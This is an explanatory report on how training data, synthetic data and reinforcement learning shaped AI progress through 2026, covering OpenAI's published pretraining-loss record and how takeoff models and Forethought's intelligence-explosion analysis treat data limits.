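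Hardware trends may also make generation less expensive relative to training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents and generating long chains of reasoning both depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips. If data generation benefited equally, the chip time it needs fell by more than 40% relative to the FLOP it needs. Simple rewriting of short documents in large batches probably benefited less.

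Better datasets and training methods also shorten the delay. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better datasets were worth 12 times more compute, or about 1.5-fold a year, and better models and training methods were worth 3.7 times more. If compute grew fourfold a year and better datasets continued to multiply its effect by 1.5 a year, doubling the compute required would delay progress by less than five months. However, the gains from datasets came partly from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and may become harder to repeat.

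### Why capability can improve when loss does not

The projection measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes the model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

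Those scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the best models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year on this index, while the overall frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would therefore take almost four years at the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

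Synthetic data can produce such gains even when it barely lowers average loss. A few thousand checked solutions may teach a model to find errors in its own work, but such text makes up a tiny fraction of a general prediction test. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, for example, training only on rewrites improved performance on math and code far more than on general text.

A model might also lower its average loss by getting better at predicting names, formatting or common phrases without improving on hard problems. Loss also depends on how closely the test text resembles the training data, so Patel and Han compared their models on benchmark questions instead, although this made their results noisier.

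Even pretraining loss can depart from a projection that assumes fixed methods. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. From that record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

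## The 2024 claims that data had peaked, and what happened next

By late 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly. In 2024, several of the best-known people in AI had said that such progress was ending, and most of them blamed a shortage of human data. They combined three claims that need separate evidence: that developers had used up human text, that pretraining was bringing smaller gains, and that synthetic data would replace human data.

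### What people said, and on what evidence

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. In the findings quoted by the Obsolete Newsletter (2024), OpenAI employees who had used Orion said it was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was stronger at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding, and it could cost more to run. Employees and other researchers offered two explanations: high-quality data was running out, and the synthetic data added to make up for it was making the new model too much like the old ones.

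Within days, Reuters published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three anonymous sources told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at large labs trying to outperform GPT-4.

Sutskever made the argument about data explicit in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, while accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper. He said that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet, so "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. He said AI agents, synthetic data or more computation at the time of use might succeed it.

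Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, went further in a livestreamed interview in January 2025. He said AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during 2024, and that the only way to supplement it was with synthetic data that models would write and grade themselves. He also warned that this would be difficult, because a model can't easily distinguish its correct answers from made-up ones.

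Neither Sutskever nor Musk gave a figure for the stock of text or for how much of it anyone had used. The reports about Orion had better evidence because they came from people who had used the model, but those people were comparing impressions and guessing at the causes. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors, which gave it a reason to say that spending more on scale no longer worked.

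### Who disagreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already expressed doubts about synthetic data in May 2024, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. OpenAI had generated a lot of it for experiments, but Altman said it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. He argued that a good method should learn more from less data, and that quality matters whether a person or a model wrote the text. Compute would not have ruled out the approach he described. A quadrillion tokens is more than three times the effective stock of human text, but generating that many with a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

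When the Orion story came out, Altman posted that "there is no wall". Researchers who accepted that text was limited were often relaxed about it too. In a December 2024 Nature feature, Villalobos, who led the forecast that text would run out around 2028, said, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies". Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that models trained on most of the internet might need thinking time more than additional text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that text was the wrong thing to count. He estimated that a four-year-old child has taken in 50 times more data through sight than a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens.

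Shayne Longpre, who audits AI datasets at MIT, was more worried and strongly suspected that the shortage had already begun to affect developers. Longpre and colleagues had measured how much of the best and most-used web text was off limits to particular crawlers. The share rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. The amount of text that a developer could collect with permission therefore shrank, even though the total amount of human writing did not.

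### Why a shortage of text and weak pretraining are different problems

Musk's version of the claim does not fit the datasets that developers have disclosed. The largest of these in 2024 and 2025 had between 15 and 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, compared with an estimated 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable public text. Developers may well have used most of the best text by then, but that is a weaker claim than Musk's.

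Gains from pretraining can also shrink while plenty of text remains. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that most reports attributed the smaller gains to a lack of good data, but that the public evidence was equally consistent with low returns from further training on reasonably good data. Better filtering could make this worse, because a developer who trains on the best pages first has only less useful ones left to add.

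Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, gave some information about which problem the company had. Redwood Research thought it was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and suspected that it looked weak mainly because such a large model was inconvenient to improve with reinforcement learning. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o, and soon withdrew the model from its developer service.

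In an OpenAI podcast that April, Altman said that compute no longer limited the best models the company could make. Daniel Selsam, a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5, explained that data grows much more slowly than compute, so data eventually becomes the bottleneck. This is the most direct evidence that a leading developer felt a shortage of data. But OpenAI had not necessarily run out of text, because a developer becomes limited by data as soon as more good text would help more than more compute, which can happen long before it has used all the text on the web.

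### What developers did next

#### More synthetic text in pretraining

Microsoft's Phi-4, released the same week as Sutskever's talk, relied on synthetic data more heavily than any other well-documented model of the time. According to its technical report, the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and 40% of them came from synthetic datasets that contained only 290 billion distinct tokens. Microsoft therefore made almost 14 passes over the synthetic text, compared with 1.2 over ordinary web text. Rewritten web pages made up another 15% of the training tokens.

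GPT-4o generated much of Phi-4's synthetic training text, yet Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and competition math (80.4% to 74.6%). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored only 3.0% to GPT-4o's 39.4%. Part of that gap comes from Phi-4's small size, and part from its training to decline questions it could not answer. But the gap also fits the results of controlled experiments, in which synthetic data helped much more with reasoning than with obscure facts.

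Moonshot AI used rewriting for factual knowledge in Kimi K2. In its report, an early version of the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after ten epochs on the original text, and 28.9% after one epoch on ten different rewrites. But Moonshot AI rewrote each of its larger collections at most twice. Arcee used rewriting more extensively in 2026. Its data supplier, Datology AI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

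Synthetic data is therefore now common in pretraining, sometimes making up as much as half of the data. But most synthetic data restates human documents, so developers still need the originals. No developer has reported training a large general model on synthetic text alone, and none has disclosed a synthetic dataset close to Altman's quadrillion tokens.

#### Reinforcement learning

The larger change was in what developers did after pretraining. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Redwood Research reports that its successor, o3, used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute, and guesses that this was similar to GPT-4's pretraining compute. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. DeepSeek's December 2025 report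 on V3.2 gave a lower figure, with all post-training using just over 10% as much compute as pretraining.

This bet succeeded quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to around April 2024. Anyone who had predicted that a shortage of text would slow AI progress would have been wrong within a year, even if they were right about the shortage.

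Some developers have avoided training on other models' output. Microsoft AI (2026), a separate group from the one that built Phi-4, based its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It argues that a model trained to imitate a stronger one learns skills faster but is harder to steer. The team instead designed its reinforcement learning to continue for many thousands of steps, with the score rising by a similar amount each time compute increased by the same factor.

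#### Paying for experts and task environments

Reinforcement learning needs what developers call environments, which combine tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to score the results. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug and a set of tests, or an imitation of an office program in which the model has to file an expense claim. By May 2025, Redwood Research believed that the limit on reinforcement learning was the number of useful environments, and described this as another kind of data shortage. It expected developers to overcome the shortage fairly soon, but was unsure how many environments people would have to build by hand.

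Some of the work is automated. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 describes training the model to use more than 20,000 synthetic tools and 3,000 real ones in simulated tasks. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments for V3.2. But the leading companies also spend heavily on people. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* states that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and grade training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year.

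These sums suggest that synthetic text doesn't simply replace human work. At the FinePhrase dataset's measured price of $91 per billion tokens, $1 billion would buy about 11,000 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, dozens of times the effective stock of human text. Companies that could buy that much text chose to pay doctors, lawyers and programmers as well. They evidently want something that rewritten web pages don't provide, such as difficult tasks, reliable grading and examples of how experts work. The human contribution is now smaller in volume and far more expensive per token.

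### What closed labs do not disclose

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models, because the companies with the strongest models say little about their training data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature that the company used public data, partnerships for non-public data, synthetic data and data from human trainers, but gave no proportions. OpenAI did not disclose the size of o1 or of its dataset. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether synthetic text makes up 5% or 50% of these companies' pretraining data, or whether the companies have started repeating their human text many times.

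Outside reviewers who see internal evidence often cannot share it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to information about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Disclosing data recipes would carry the same commercial risk.

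### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI made a large exception in November 2026, when Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models (models before post-training) since GPT-3.5. The figures cover 13 models and measure loss on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that agreeing on shared safety measures was more urgent.

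The table combines OpenAI's figures with capability scores from Anthropic's response. The losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 2026 model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the response. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score (AECI) |
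|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model behind OpenAI's first major results in mathematics | 0.76 | |

Log-perplexity is another name for loss. A value of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. This rises to 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. The losses are low because code is more predictable than prose.

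Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which loss would reach roughly five months after 0.76 at the new rate.

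The sevenfold difference depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. Even the slow improvement before 2026 came mostly from one step. A rate of 0.022 a year adds up to 0.07 over a little more than three years, while the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

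The people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore describing OpenAI's situation fairly accurately, but they were wrong to predict that pretraining was coming to an end. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the record as proof that pretraining continued to matter while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

A flat line also leaves out some of the progress before 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's original price, so it had probably found a way to get the same loss from a much cheaper model. Loss did fall when OpenAI trained a larger model, GPT-4.5, which scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on AECI. However, reinforcement learning on GPT-4o's base model produced a bigger gain with o1, without GPT-4.5's high price per token.

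#### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. It also reports a concern about OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, the loss would rise by about 0.027, more than a year of progress at the old rate. That could have made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it can't explain the fall in 2026, long after the change.

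The choice of test text matters more, because progress at predicting OpenAI's code may not mean equal progress at predicting history books. The bias could also grow with time. If OpenAI's models helped write some of the code in the test set, newer models that write code in a similar style would predict it better for reasons unrelated to general ability.

One result from open models makes this less worrying. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity and found that newer ones still scored higher. At equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of training data, so code seems to be a reasonable stand-in for other text, at least among open models.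 The 52% figure also implies that roughly half of open models' progress came from outside pretraining.

### Compute, data and research as explanations

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI caught up on pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI could then use the compute it had accumulated for a series of larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats the catch-up as the default explanation and does not claim to have shown it.

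As a rough check, the Chinchilla law with corrected constants implies that ten times more compute removes about 34% of reducible loss. The result depends on the loss floor for this code, which no one has published but must be below 0.76. The middle column of the table shows how much a tenfold increase in compute should have lowered the loss after GPT-4. The last column shows how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with unchanged methods and plentiful data.

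| Assumed floor | Expected fall from ten times more compute than GPT-4 | Compute needed to get from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 4 times more |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 11 times more |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 34 times more |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | 100 times more |

Redwood Research thought that GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model to have clearly used ten times more effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in training efficiency) than GPT-4. Its loss was only 0.034 lower. Even if the new tokenizer hid another 0.027, the gain would be smaller than in any row of the table. A lower floor makes the improvement in 2026 look easy but GPT-4.5 look much worse, so no floor makes both results look normal. The constants come from general text and may not suit code, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that OpenAI changed more than compute.

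Compute could still account for much of the fall. If OpenAI's pretraining runs stopped growing for two years while compute elsewhere grew fivefold a year, OpenAI could have caught up by increasing its compute 25-fold, which is between the second and third rows. Under the Chinchilla rule, that would require about five times as much training data. Either OpenAI still had suitable human text, which would be evidence against the claim that developers had used it up, or it used repeated and synthetic text to make up the difference.

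A change in the data could also lower this particular loss without much more compute. In the largest experiment by Roberts and colleagues, rewrites cut the loss on code by 44%, because the human text contained little code. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76, or only about 16%. Its earlier datasets surely had far more code than those in the experiment, so adding code would have had a smaller effect. Still, more code, or model-written code that had passed its tests, might explain part of the fall. The mix of data might also help explain GPT-4.5, which employees had said was better at language than at coding. Raschka suggests more generally that some of the gains may come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include.

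The effect of better training methods is the hardest of the three to isolate, because the same research can improve the data, the architecture and the stability of large runs. Brockman's description of Spud suggests that research was a major cause. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to what AI has brought about in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. On this view, the largest effect of AI-driven research is still to come, and it remains unclear how much that research had contributed by 2026.

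Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies use different test sets, so only the slopes are comparable. But if the whole industry had run out of useful text in 2024, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. OpenAI's plateau therefore looks more like the result of its own difficulties, or of its decision to favor cheaper models and reinforcement learning, than of a general limit on data.

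As with GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's models improved while their loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, according to oaoage. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, but its models' scores did not visibly rise faster on Epoch AI's index or on a similar one from METR. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this skill and better prediction. Techkoll notes that they present this only as a possible explanation.

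nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds a pattern that fits the same idea. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while its pretraining loss was flat, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which nostalgebraist attributes to large-scale reinforcement learning arriving at different times. If that is right, training on checked attempts did more for capability in those years than any synthetic replacement for web text.

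Outsiders would need to know each model's share of synthetic training tokens, and its loss on human prose as well as code, to find out how much generated data contributed to the 2026 drop in loss. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI's chart plots them only by release date.

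## How models of AI takeoff and timelines treat data

Outsiders can't tell how much compute, data and better methods each contributed to OpenAI's recent progress. Researchers who build mathematical models of AI's future have a similar problem, because they need to know how fast AI improves apart from growth in compute, and that improvement comes from both better training methods and better data. Three of the most detailed models combine the two in a single quantity, usually called software progress, so none of them can represent a data shortage directly.

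### Where data sits in the equations

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines Ajeya Cotra's earlier framework for predicting when advanced AI will arrive with economists' models of automation. Its central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

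effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of three growth rates, and none of them is for data. The model treats all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute, according to the version of the report on the website of Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called. A better dataset that lets a developer reach the same ability with half the compute therefore has to count as a doubling of software, just as a better training algorithm would.

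Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, follows a loop in which investment improves AI, AI automates work, and the growing economy invests more in AI. Its equation for software is

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, and the left side is its growth rate. I is spending on software research, θ sets how productive that research is, and λ sets how much an increase in spending helps. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

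Epoch AI acknowledges that its GATE model leaves out the availability, cost and quality of data, and warns that the model's dates for automation could therefore be too early, especially for physical tasks, where data can be expensive to collect. *GATE* mentions synthetic data only in a footnote, which lists generating it as one of the phases of training. The model's total for training compute could therefore include the compute used to generate data, but the model has no equation in which developers generate more data when human text is scarce.

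The third model, from the AI Futures Project, forecasts milestones such as the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. It estimates the effective compute this would take by extrapolating the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Its equation for software efficiency is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

Dividing both sides by S gives almost the same form as Epoch AI's equation, with β in place of φ. Research effort is the product of research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labor and compute, but not on data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that the model implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress.

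One of them, Eli Lifland, got a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder from the model, then moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. Lifland guesses that modeling data would push the date back "a bit", at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, but doesn't say how much of the year-and-a-half adjustment is due to data.

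The assumed rate of software progress strongly affects all such dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data on both, the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If much of the faster software progress came from better data, these forecasts assume that developers will keep finding or making better data at the same rate.

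### How much software progress comes from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters account for compute and label the remaining progress "algorithmic", when most of it comes from better data. The main example is a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which have nearly the same architecture and training setup, although Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks people want models to do. It included large amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

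Developers chose much of that data to raise benchmark scores, so part of the progress measured in this comparison may be better preparation for the test. Millidge makes the same point, comparing Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam since birth.

Millidge says the essay rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. As a direct test, Millidge proposes training an old and a new model design on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the new design or the new data helps more.

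#### The experiment by Patel and Han

Patel and Han ran a test of this kind by comparing datasets and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe (an architecture with its training settings) and one public dataset, then trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection that a trained classifier filtered for usefulness. Compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, then calculated how much more compute the 2019 version would have needed to match each result.

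| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Recipe only | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | About 15-fold |

The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but changing both the recipe and the dataset gave only about a 15-fold gain. Data's share of that gain therefore depends on which change is counted first. If the recipe is counted first, its 3.7-fold gain leaves a fourfold gain for data, about half of the total on a logarithmic scale. If data is counted first, its share is about nine tenths. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding separate effects for recipe and dataset explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, the compute gains don't have to multiply just because the effects on scores add.

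The experiment probably overstates data's share at the frontier. Its largest models used about a millionth of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so filling them with carefully chosen text matters more. Many improvements in model design were also meant to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, and tiny runs can't show that benefit. The benchmarks favored some datasets as well. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions resemble ordinary web prose.

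Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is the most important limit on using their work to forecast data shortages. Most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain came from collecting and sorting human text. They write that if synthetic data adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also did not study reinforcement learning.

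#### Objections

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and these could explain much of the progress that Millidge credits to data. Epoch AI describes small experiments that compared the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times.

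The experimenters estimate that better algorithms account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while earlier estimates put the total gain at 22,000-fold. That would leave roughly a threefold gain for data and everything else. But the result doesn't contradict Millidge's claim, because it relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and the experiments measured loss, which can miss gains in usefulness.

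Other evidence shows that methods can improve quickly while the data stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a target loss on a fixed dataset, participants cut the training time about 25-fold in under two years.

The distinction between better data and better algorithms is also debatable, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data. For a forecast, how a gain is classified matters less than whether developers can repeat it. Filtering the web can only help so much, because even the best filter can only find good pages that already exist, but a better way to generate and check problems might keep working as models improve.

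#### Compute that looks like software progress

Synthetic data can also make software progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI points out that estimates of software progress usually count only the compute used to train the final model, not the larger model that helped produce its training data. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The usual method counts this as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

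Copying from an existing model doesn't make the strongest model stronger, so a takeoff model that includes gains from copying in S will overestimate progress at the frontier. Copying can't fully explain the fast progress that studies have measured, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

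#### What happens to a forecast if data stops improving

Suppose software efficiency grows threefold a year, a common older estimate, and two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale comes from improvements in data. If data stopped improving, software efficiency would grow only 1.44-fold a year. With physical compute growing fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.9 years instead of 2.8.

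The effect is much larger in a software intelligence explosion, where nearly all progress has to come from software. Progress would start three times slower, and it might never accelerate. Models of such an explosion usually summarize the outcome in a number called r, which is λ/φ in Epoch AI's equation. If AI systems do the research, each improvement in software lets them do more research on the same hardware. This feedback is strong enough to speed up progress when r is above 1, but it fades when r is below 1.

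According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Removing two thirds of software growth from the calculation, with research effort unchanged, would reduce an r of 1.5 to 0.5. The older estimates also assumed that software efficiency grows threefold each year, and assuming tenfold growth instead would roughly double r (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). The share of software growth attributed to data therefore affects the estimate about as much as the disputed speed of software progress does.

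This example assumes that data gains end completely, which is too pessimistic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of dataset improvements made in the past by experiment, so these might come faster once AI does the research. Data progress may also depend less on hardware. An explosion that relied on methods that work only in ever larger training runs would soon need more chips, but Epoch AI suggests that better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to sustain one.

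### Forethought's case that data slows an explosion without stopping it

In September 2026, Forethought examined whether inadequate data quantity, quality or coverage could prevent a software intelligence explosion. It considered three periods: the time until AI matches human AI researchers, the explosion itself, and the spread of AI through the economy afterwards.

Forethought finds a serious delay most plausible in the first period. Plenty of code is available for training, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If skills gained through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

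Forethought does not expect the amount of training data to matter during the intelligence explosion. The forecasts assume that AI will reach the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same dataset in many experiments. Training data also couldn't grow much, because there would be no additional compute to train on it.

#### The human-quality ceiling

Quality is more of a problem. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Examples near this ceiling include an expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment and a task in which AI has to rebuild a complex program people wrote. To get such data, OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as examples.

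Until training data matches the quality of the best human work, developers can improve it by finding better human examples. After that, AI has to spend scarce compute creating better examples, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought doesn't think improvement would stop there, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. People already build tasks they could not solve themselves.

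Data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. Forethought acknowledges that if software progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect of approaching it is probably small. But the absence of a slowdown would be limited evidence, because developers can still turn to human experts and human-made software when generated data falls short.

#### New techniques without a human-written literature

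If AI invents methods that no person has written about, human-written training data won't cover them. This is a problem because today's models need far more examples than people do. Forethought estimates that a language model learns from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. An AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them again on new ones.

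A company could avoid methods that are hard for AI to learn instead of generating examples of each new method, but that would rule out promising research. Forethought expects the problem to end once AI can learn from as few examples as people do, which will probably happen only late in the explosion.

A reader commenting on Forethought's essay questions whether the explosion could get that far. Good judgment about experiments goes out of date as a field moves, so AI systems doing research would constantly have to relearn it from a few recent results. If that takes human-level learning efficiency, progress may not be able to accelerate until AI has it. Forethought had already argued in the essay that AI could make up for slow learning with speed, numbers and constant testing. Neither side has measured how much these strengths would help.

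#### After the explosion

Forethought expects AI to learn most jobs in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would collect 300 years of experience in four months. Companies might refuse to hand over this data because it often sets them apart from competitors, but Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them. The one-year forecast applies only if the explosion has already produced AI that learns as efficiently as people, so it gives little reason to expect a quick solution for today's models.

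### What if better data gets harder to make at each level?

Forethought estimates that data problems would probably no more than double the length of an intelligence explosion, and argues that they would not stop progress from accelerating. That argument depends on data problems slowing every stage by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both stages 50% longer, the stages take 6 months and 1.5 months, for a total of 7.5 months instead of 5. The second stage is still a quarter as long as the first.

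In Epoch AI's equation, this amounts to dividing θ by 1.5. Such a change slows progress but doesn't affect whether it accelerates, which depends on the exponents. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and research effort rises in proportion to S, the equation becomes

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(λ−φ)

and progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ. Now suppose better data gets harder to make as AI improves, so that data problems multiply the length of each stage by a factor that grows as S^δ. Progress then accelerates only if

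λ > φ + δ

Acceleration can therefore continue even if the handicap grows, as long as the handicap grows more slowly than the stages would otherwise shrink. In Forethought's example, the second stage is a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple between them to cancel the acceleration, which seems unlikely.

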